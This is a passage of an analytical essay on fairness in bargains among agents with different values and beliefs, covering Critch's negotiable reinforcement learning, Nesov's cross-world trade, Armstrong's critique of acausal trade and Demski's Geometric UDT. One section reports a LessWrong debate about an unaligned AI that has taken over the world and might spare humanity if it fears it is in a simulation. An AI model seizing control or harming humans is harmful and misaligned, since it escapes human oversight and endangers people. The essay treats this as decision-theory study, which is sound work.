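Diamond's objection applies when a good can go to only one party. In the resource example nobody needs a lottery, because Ann and Bob can divide their spending. But suppose there are 100 regions, each with a planet that can serve only one of Ann's and Bob's values. Each planet is worth 0.04 to whoever gets it, so the total is always 4, as in the original example. The equally weighted sum is the same whether every planet goes to Ann, one coin toss decides who gets them all, or a separate coin is tossed in each region.

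The figures below were calculated for this report and do not come from the literature. The last column uses the earlier ex post measure, the expected equally distributed equivalent with square roots.

| Method | Ann's share of the planets | Chance that Bob gets nothing | Ex post value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Ann | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| One toss for all | 100% or 0% | 50% | 1 |
| Separate tosses | 50%, give or take 5 | About 1 in 10³⁰ | 1.99 |

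If a fair coin toss decides each of 100 regions, the number each side wins has a standard deviation of 5 (the square root of 100 × ½ × ½), or 5 percentage points. With 10,000 regions, the standard deviation would be only half a percentage point. So when luck is independent across many regions, each side's share tends to be close to its expected share.

This removes most of the conflict between judging chances and judging outcomes. Someone who cares only about final distributions can now agree with Diamond that tossing is better than giving Ann everything, because separate tosses lead to nearly equal shares. They can also prefer the tosses to a safe share of 1.5 each. An equally weighted sum still permits giving every planet to Ann, but one can now object to this whether or not a chance has value apart from what it leads to.

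More regions don't help if they all face the same uncertainty. Suppose an unknown law of physics determines whose values are achievable everywhere. Bob then has an even chance of getting nothing anywhere, as in Diamond's case. The same could happen if agents randomize badly. Treutlein notes that separate randomization would normally be independent. But if every civilization decides using the same unknown digit of π, they will all get the same answer.

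Even a weak common influence limits how far the shares settle. If each pair of regions has a correlation of ρ, the variance of Ann's share with N regions is

¼ × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With a correlation of only 0.04, the standard deviation never falls below 10 percentage points, however many regions there are. Agents who cooperate because they reason alike should therefore check whether they are also relying on the same uncertain facts.

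A chance of winning in each region amounts to a share of the total only for parties who care about the total across regions. An inhabitant of one region who wants the planet there for their own use either gets it or doesn't, and a fair result elsewhere doesn't compensate them. The calculation therefore works for widely shared values, such as reducing suffering or creating art, but it doesn't answer Diamond's objection as it applies to individual people.

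Indifference can also cause problems when agents act separately. In Treutlein's example, two agents can each transfer utility between themselves one to one, and each would have 0 without a deal. The Nash solution gives them 1 each, but many combinations of actions produce this. If one agent chooses (2, −1), expecting the other to balance it, and the other chooses (0.5, 0.5), they end up with (2.5, −0.5). Both have maximized the equally weighted sum, but one is worse off than without a deal. Treutlein thinks such ties are unlikely in practice, and that a symmetrical choice such as (0.5, 0.5) would often stand out.

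### When the parties make different predictions

Agents without a common prior can, in effect, bet on how much weight each one's utility will get. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them. Each knows the other's beliefs, but they still disagree. Critch proves that as observations come in, a Pareto optimal policy must give more weight to the utility of whichever party predicted them better.

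*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell 2017) illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between its two owners, here called Ann and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Ann is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, although neither cares about the colour. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ann when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

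No fixed weights can produce this policy. If the weights are equal, the robot always cuts the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. It gives one person everything only if that person has more than two-thirds of the total weight, and with fixed weights it would then favour the same person whatever the colour. The optimal policy instead chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ P₁(o) E₁ + w₂ P₂(o) E₂,

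where w₁ and w₂ are the initial weights, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that Ann and Bob gave to what the robot has observed, and E₁ and E₂ are their expected utilities, each calculated using that person's own beliefs. If the initial weights are equal and the cake is red, Ann has 90% of the weight and gets the whole cake. If they had been only 60% sure of their predictions, the winner would have had 60% of the weight and the robot would still have cut the cake.

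The formula resembles the way a rational person updates beliefs, but it changes whose interests the machine serves. Small differences in accuracy can add up. If Ann gives each of ten successive observations a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives each 0.4, her weight ends up about 58 times his. If Ann and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and the weights stay fixed, as Harsanyi's do.

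Bob therefore loses influence over later decisions because he was wrong about something that need not concern his values. His complaint is weaker if he understood the policy and agreed to it, since he expected 27 and was willing to take the risk. But the agreement has the same flaw as the duel in the previous section, because no single probability makes the bet better than sharing for both of them. At even odds, each would expect only 15 from it.

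Critch acknowledges that Pareto optimality is not enough for a satisfactory agreement, because a policy that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto optimal. The parties would also need to consider their alternatives to a deal and what they could learn from each other. If Ann knows that Bob has seen evidence she has not, she should take his prediction seriously before betting against it.

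Critch's theorem concerns a machine whose owners can discuss their beliefs, so applying it to distant civilizations requires assuming that they can infer each other's priors as well as values. If they did so and adopted a Pareto optimal policy, a civilization with a mistaken theory of physics could lose most of its weight in every region, because the evidence against its theory would be the same everywhere.

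## Agents left with nothing in the realized world

The distant civilizations in the previous section all exist, so a civilization that gives something up at home can expect its values to gain elsewhere. But if an agent's partner in a bargain might not exist, the agent can keep its side and get nothing in return in the realized world, the possible world that turns out to be actual.

Such a bargain can be fair without giving the loser a reason to keep it. Suppose two strangers would have agreed, if they had met, to share any inheritance equally. The terms are fair, but the one who inherits may see no reason to give half the money to someone they never spoke to.

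### One agent in each world

Vladimir Nesov described a simple case in 2009, in the discussion under *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. History can go in two equally likely ways, one producing agent A and the other agent B. Whichever agent exists can produce some utility for itself or a larger amount for the other agent. Nesov left the amounts open, so let them be 1 and 3.

A can benefit B in this sense even though B does not exist in A's world. For instance, if B values art, A can make art. The table gives A's utility and then B's.

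| Policy | World with A | World with B | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each serves itself | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Each serves the other | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Trading triples each agent's expected utility. But the agent that actually exists is certain to get 0 instead of 1.

One commenter called this an ordinary prisoner's dilemma spread over two worlds. The expected utilities support that description, because each agent does better by serving itself whatever the other would do. If B would serve A but A would serve itself, for example, A expects 2 and B expects nothing. The commenter complained that Nesov had given no mechanism to make the agents cooperate. Nesov answered by assuming that each can tell whether the other would keep the deal, as Omega can in the counterfactual mugging, so an agent that would serve itself finds no partner.

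The trade also depends on both agents having a reasonable chance of existing. If A exists with probability p, trading changes its expected utility from p to 3(1 − p), so A gains only if p is below three-quarters. B gains only if p is above one-quarter. If A has a 90% chance of existing, it should offer less, because even if B gave up everything in its own world, A would gain only by giving up less than a third of its unit. B would gain if A gave up as little as a twenty-fifth. One participant remarked that probability helps determine an agent's bargaining power.

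Nesov added the condition that a bargain among many possible agents should be better for its members than anything a smaller group of them could arrange without the rest. This would exclude the three-player bargain in the previous section, in which Ann and Bob could have done better without Carol.

### Whether an absent agent counts

Utilitarians and ex ante egalitarians both approve of the trade. It raises the expected sum from 1 to 3 and the sum of the square roots of expected utilities from 1.41 to 2.45. It also keeps the two expectations equal.

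Ex post egalitarians must first decide who counts. If both agents count in each world, the trade replaces (1, 0) with (0, 3) in A's world and (0, 1) with (3, 0) in B's. As in Diamond's coin toss, one agent gets the whole prize, but here the trade makes the prize larger. With a square-root transformation, the equally distributed equivalent rises from 0.25 to 0.75 in both worlds. The trade also raises each agent's expectation, so it is better by both ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance.

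If only the agent that exists counts, the trade replaces 1 with 0 in both worlds. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument from full information then counts against the trade. A judge who knew which world was actual would reject the trade in either world, so a judge who doesn't know should reject it too.

Someone who looks only at expected utilities faces the same choice, because expectations depend on how one describes the agents. Each agent expects 1.5 from the trade under the names "A" and "B", but one of them expects nothing under the description "the agent that exists". Mahtani's version of ex ante Pareto therefore does not support the trade, because it requires a policy to be better under every way of naming people.

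Another commenter objected that A cannot produce utility for B, because there is no B in A's world. Nesov replied that utility measures how good a situation is by someone's standards, and a measure has no location. People also care about worlds they are not in. Hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life if it meant eternal torture for everybody else after their death. The commenter accepted Nesov's view. *Acausal Trade*, a LessWrong reference entry, makes a similar point about the past, noting that people wish long-dead strangers had not suffered, although they can never contact them.

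These examples make it plausible that an agent can care about a world without being in it, but they don't settle whether fairness requires anyone to serve an absent agent. The people who would suffer after your death will exist, and the long-dead strangers did exist, but B never exists in A's world. A couple who never had children owe nothing to the son they might have had, and it would be strange for them to act on the preferences he would have had.

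The answer probably depends on what the utilities measure. If they measure how well an agent's life goes, the trade makes life worse for the only agent that exists. If they measure how far the world satisfies a set of values, B's absence matters less. Suppose B would have wanted to reduce suffering, and A can do so. The people A helps exist even though B doesn't. But then A has a reason to help them that does not depend on any bargain with B.

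### Insurance that comes too late

Even if the bargain was fair, A may have no reason to keep it. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, considers the idea that every agent should follow a compromise among all possible agents' values, without updating on its own existence. He argues that an existing agent gains nothing by agreeing to this.

He contrasts the proposal with cases where agents gain by changing how they make decisions. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers you an open box containing some money and a closed box that may contain much more. The predictor has filled the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. An agent who expects to face this choice can profit by becoming the kind of agent that takes only the closed box.

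The counterfactual mugging, in which Omega rewards people on heads if they would have paid $100 on tails, works the same way for an agent who thinks about it early enough. But an agent who first hears of the game when Omega announces that the coin has landed tails can no longer earn anything by committing to pay. Armstrong allows that there may be philosophical arguments for paying, but says there is none from profit.

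Armstrong also replaces the coin with the question of whether 17 × 19 is 323. Most people are unsure for a moment, and during that moment they could commit to paying Omega whatever the answer is. He thinks it is clearly better to do the multiplication first. The product is 323, so an agent that checks keeps its $100.

Most reasonable agents will have adopted a policy of paying long before they meet Omega, but no agent can adopt a policy before it exists. Suppose Omega tells you there was an even chance you would have been born with completely different values, which you find stupid. Serving those values would be your side of a deal with the person you might have been. You have had your own values since your life began, so the deal was never in your interest. Armstrong concludes that it is always too late to insure against never existing. In Nesov's example, from the moment A exists, it loses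 1 and gains nothing by keeping the bargain.

He allows some exceptions:

- Someone might simulate both possible agents before either exists, and the simulations could make a deal. The deal would be profitable for the simulations and not for the real agent. But an agent that can't tell whether it is a simulation might gain by agreeing.
- A large network of agents might enforce the compromise, so that refusing to join would be costly.
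- Other possible worlds might be just as real as this one, and the agent might care about what happens in them. The deal would then be ordinary acausal trade, like a deal with a distant part of one's own world.

In each exception, an agent that already exists has something to gain by agreeing. Armstrong's argument still applies to an agent that is certain it is real, faces no enforcement and cares only about the actual world.

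The argument is about profit, though, and doesn't settle whether the bargain was fair. A might accept that the bargain treated both possible agents equally and still see nothing to gain by keeping it. Armstrong's conclusion would be the same if the trade had offered A a million units in B's world instead of three.

### Agents committed from the start

An updateless agent does not need to buy the insurance after it comes into existence. It treats its own existence, like the news that the coin landed tails, as no reason to change its policy.

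Nesov gave a general argument for this attitude in the 2009 discussion. A commenter had said that paying is the best rule to adopt before Omega's toss, but that keeping the money is the best rule after learning that the coin landed tails. Nesov answered that the original plan could have included any rule one might adopt afterwards, as a clause that takes effect on tails. "Keep the money on tails" was therefore already an option before the toss, and it was worse than paying.

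The argument is persuasive for a person who existed before the toss and wants one consistent plan. It is less persuasive for A, because nobody was there to make the original plan. A can work out which plan would have looked best under some prior, but it needs a reason to care about that prior, and its own expected gain cannot be the reason.

Armstrong notes that an agent that rejects the deal will never have a reason to change its mind, since it would gain nothing by accepting. An updateless agent that keeps the deal has no reason to change either, because it evaluates policies by the prior, and on the prior its expected utility would fall from 1.5 to 0.5 if everyone refused to trade. Each kind of agent therefore approves of its own policy, so Armstrong's argument cannot show that the updateless agent has made a mistake. An agent's choice will depend largely on how it acquired its way of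 making decisions.

Armstrong says that humans are not ideal updateless agents and need not honour such deals, and that the same goes for the agents they create. But creators who do not yet know whether they will produce A or B could commit their creation to the trade. Whether they should want to depends, again, on who counts. If they want A's values satisfied in B's world as well as in A's, the trade is a good one. If they only want whichever agent they create to do well, the trade is certain to disappoint them.

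The most common objection to acausal trade is that an agent could back out at the last moment. *Acausal Trade* answers that a partner who predicts well will foresee this and refuse to cooperate. This is a good answer if B is in another region of the same world, because A would lose something real if B refused. In Nesov's example, it shows only that agents that back out do worse on average across the two worlds. A already knows that B's world is not actual, so B's refusal there takes nothing from A's world.

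### Partners who turn out not to exist

LessWrong users debated a scheme of this kind in 2024. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, considers what might stop an AI with harmful goals from killing everyone after it has taken over the world. He proposes that if humanity instead builds an AI that shares its goals, humanity should later simulate many worlds in which an AI takes over, and give ten real planets to any simulated AI that leaves the humans on Earth in peace. An AI that had really taken over could not rule out that it was in such a simulation, so it might spare the Earth to be safe.

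Matolcsi regards this as essentially acausal trade between the worlds where humanity succeeds and those where it fails. In effect, humanity would insure itself against failure by giving something up in the worlds where it succeeds. Nesov had similarly suggested in 2009 that a machine that had wiped out humanity might later restore it, as its side of a bargain with the AI that humanity could have built instead.

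Nate Soares, an AI researcher who had argued in 2022 that decision theory would not save humanity, doubted that the successful worlds would have enough resources to trade. He thought the outcome might already be almost entirely settled. If success required 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, the successful worlds would make up only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total and could hardly secure a single star for the others. One commenter added that nobody would join a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already had a large tumour. Another replied that people might well have joined one with him when he was ten, before he started smoking.

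James Faville developed this second line of thought in a comment on the debate. Faville sees nothing unusual in trading with agents who turn out not to exist. Such trades can be worth making if the partner had some chance of existing according to a less informed prior. On the figures in the debate, humanity has about a 15% chance of success. Faville thinks traders would discount its offers by something like this figure rather than by 2⁻⁷⁵.

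Matolcsi's exchange rate gives a rough idea of the gains. If an AI gives up one planet in return for ten, and there is a 15% chance that the civilization that would give the ten exists, the AI can expect to receive 1.5 planets on average for each one it gives up, but it has an 85% chance of losing its planet for nothing. An AI that cares only about its expected number of planets should accept.

Faville mentions two advantages of dealing with partners who may not exist. Some of them will be so eager to avoid disaster that they offer very good terms, as humans might. A trader willing to consider them also has more offers to choose from. But it will more often give something up and get nothing back, so its partners have to offer enough to compensate for this risk. Faville expects that they often will.

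Soares and Faville also disagreed about what the traders would have to ignore. Soares thought that a civilization's chance of success was closely tied to how well it reasons, and that a trader could hardly set this aside while reasoning about the deal. Faville replied that the trader would be the AI that a civilization builds, whose reasoning need not depend on how competent its makers were. Such a trader could consider everything about the physical history of a partner's civilization. It would ignore only some of the logical facts needed to work out whether that history leads to success, much as one might ignore a digit of π.

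Faville's reply is a reasonable answer to Soares but not to Armstrong. It explains why an updateless trader might do very well on average. An AI that has already updated on its partner's nonexistence will still expect only a loss from the trade, unless, as in Matolcsi's proposal, it suspects it is in a simulation. That suspicion is one of Armstrong's exceptions, so the proposal depends largely on the simulations.

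### What an insurance buyer wants

Faville qualifies his argument in one important way. People buy insurance to secure an acceptable outcome, so a deal with a high expected value and a large chance of disaster is of little use to them. A risk-averse buyer may therefore prefer partners who really exist. (He adds that an agent could first make some profitable gambles, and then use the extra resources to buy a guarantee.)

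Matolcsi, for example, says that a total utilitarian should reject his scheme, since humanity would give up more than one planet for each Earth it saved. He supports it because he does not want his friends and their children to die. Like most insurance, the scheme gives up more than it is expected to return, and it appeals only to someone who cares especially about avoiding the worst result.

By this standard, Nesov's trade is not insurance. Without the trade, A's values have an even chance of getting 1 or nothing, and with it they have an even chance of getting 3 or nothing. The trade moves the bad outcome from the world without A to the world with A, but makes it no less likely and no less bad.

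The agents could insure themselves properly if they could divide their efforts. Suppose each agent has one unit of effort, and every fraction it gives up produces three times as much for the other. The figures below are the same in both worlds, and the last column uses square roots.

| Share given up | Existing agent gets | Absent agent gets | Each agent expects | Equally distributed equivalent |
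|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One-quarter | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Three-quarters | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| All | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Giving up a quarter is full insurance, because A's values then get 0.75 whether or not A exists. A very cautious buyer would choose this. An agent that maximizes its expected utility would give up everything. An ex post egalitarian who counts both agents and uses square roots would give up three-quarters.

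So even someone who thinks that absent agents count can object to a bargain that leaves the existing agent with nothing. The full trade was better than no trade, but it takes too much from the existing agent when sharing is possible. This objection is to the terms of the trade, whereas Armstrong's argument applies to every row except the first, since A would rather not give up even a quarter once it exists.

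### Rainbows or puppies

An updateless agent's prior can also lead it to ignore one party completely. Because it never updates, it may follow a policy that neglects a possibility even after overwhelming evidence that the possibility is real. In July 2023, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author proposed a partial remedy, open-minded updatelessness. According to the LessWrong entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, it lets an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on what it observes. Abram Demski defended the idea in August 2024 and offered a concrete version in November 2025.

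Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT* (short for updateless decision theory), imagines people who are about to build a very powerful AI to serve human values. They know that humans value either rainbows or puppies, and they consider the two equally likely. The AI will be able to tell which one humans value within three seconds of being switched on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

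If each hypothesis concerns only the world in which it is true, being updateless does not conflict with learning. Making rainbows in the rainbow world and puppies in the puppy world has an expected value of 95, while always making rainbows is worth only 50 and always making puppies only 45. The AI will therefore look at the evidence and do what humans want.

But human values might not stop at the actual world. Demski calls hypotheses "nosy neighbors" if they also give weight to what happens in worlds where they are false. A lover of puppies might care about what the AI would have done in the rainbow world. This doesn't require believing that the rainbow world is real. Somebody in the puppy world might simulate it in detail, for example, and the puppy lover might care about the simulated puppies. If both hypotheses care about both worlds equally, the values are:

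| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans in each world value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make the opposite in each world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An AI that maximizes the prior expectation will now always make rainbows. If humans turn out to love puppies, they get nothing they value, even though the AI learned within three seconds what they wanted.

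Demski proposes that the AI treat the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The disagreement point is the policy of an AI that does update, which makes rainbows in the rainbow world and puppies in the puppy world. The AI maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over this point, as in the Nash bargaining solution. A variant weights the gains by prior probability, as Harsanyi and Selten did.

No party to the bargain may do worse than at the disagreement point, so the puppy hypothesis gets at least 90. In this example, neither hypothesis can get more without the other getting less, so the values stay at 100 and 90.

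The AI's choice still maximizes expected utility, but under a different prior from the one its makers actually hold. Demski calls it a fair prior, and its existence is another case of the result that any efficient compromise maximizes a weighted sum. The fair prior gives puppies a probability of 10/19, or about 53%. With these odds, all four policies have an expected value of about 94.7, so only the disagreement point rules out making rainbows everywhere. Maximizing expected utility under this prior allows the AI to do what humans want but does not require it, just as maximizing Harsanyi's sum allows Diamond's coin toss without requiring it.

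One commenter thought that always making rainbows was correct, because which world is actual matters under neither hypothesis, so there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources. Demski answered that this would be right if people really valued a mixture of the two, but that if they are unsure about their true values, the rainbow policy risks an avoidable catastrophe. Demski also argued that people can know that Geometric UDT serves their true values better, whatever those are. This claim is too strong when the alternative is the rainbow policy, which gives rainbow lovers 200 instead of 100. It holds only in comparison with an AI that updates, and in this example Geometric UDT merely equals that AI.

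The guarantee also does not ensure that an agent gets anything in the realized world. Each hypothesis counts what happens in both worlds, so the last two rows of the table tie. The AI could make rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, and the puppy hypothesis would still have its 90. If people love puppies, they would then live among rainbows, and all the puppies would be in a world that is not actual.

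In Nesov's example, if A and B care about both worlds equally, each gets 1 at the disagreement point and 3 from the full trade. The product of their gains is 4, and every other division of their efforts gives a lower product. There is therefore no tie, and geometric UDT recommends the trade that leaves the existing agent with nothing. Its guarantee prevents the AI from neglecting a set of values across all the worlds combined, but those values can still get nothing in the world that turns out to be real.

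Demski points out another weakness, which appears when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose the AI's makers add two more hypotheses, that humans want as many statues as possible and that they want as few as possible. Any change in the number of statues helps one and harms the other. If neither may lose, neither can gain, so the product of the gains is zero for every acceptable policy. The rule then ranks leaving things as they are and a policy that would greatly benefit all the other hypotheses equally.

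If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can benefit one without harming another. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, and suggests looking instead for a policy that is efficient for a large coalition of hypotheses that very likely includes the true human values.

Bargains among all possible agents face the same problem, because one can imagine an opposite for any set of values. When a commenter feared that the vast number of possible values would swamp human ones, Nesov replied that an agent needs to consider only those willing to help it in return. This helps a little here, because exact opposites have nothing to offer each other and so would not trade directly. But a third agent might want to trade with both, and would have to decide which to help.

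### Answers for the agent with nothing

Suppose A exists, has kept its side of Nesov's bargain and wants to know why it should have nothing.

A utilitarian who counts B's values can justify A's sacrifice because it produced 3 units instead of 1 in the actual world. This justification doesn't depend on the bargain, since it would hold even if B would never have done the same for A. A utilitarian who counts only agents that exist has to agree with A that it should have kept its unit.

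An ex ante egalitarian can say that the bargain gave A and B equal expectations and tripled both. If past chances count, that also justifies leaving A with nothing, but if only future prospects count, A should get something back. On the square-root measure, (0.25, 2.25) scores 2 and (0, 3) scores 1.73, so once it is clear that A exists, A should keep a quarter of its unit. But if B would do the same in its own world, each agent's initial expected utility was only 1.25, compared with 1.5 if each would give up its whole unit.

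An ex post egalitarian who counts both agents would also have chosen, from the start, to let A keep a quarter of its unit. If only A counts, A should not have given up anything. Someone who gives equal weight to the ex ante and ex post values would let A keep about 7%.

Broome's theory is harder to apply. Both agents had the same chance, so A cannot complain that anyone passed it over. But Broome holds that a claim involves a duty owed to somebody, and it is hard to see how A could owe anything to an agent that never exists. Contractualists have a similar difficulty, because if A keeps its unit, nobody in the actual world can complain. On these views, the terms may have been even-handed, but A would have treated nobody unfairly by refusing to carry them out.

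These are all judgements about what would be fair or good, and they give A a reason to act only if A cares about fairness or goodness. If A cares only about its own values, it has a reason to keep the bargain if it is updateless, if it also cares about B's world, or if one of Armstrong's other exceptions applies. Otherwise it has no reason to keep the bargain, even if the terms were fair.

This puts A in a different position from Bob, whom the couple's policy left in Atlanta after he lost the job in California. Alice can tell Bob that he would have agreed to the policy while he still had something to gain from it. Nobody can say this to A, because A never existed while B's world was still possible.
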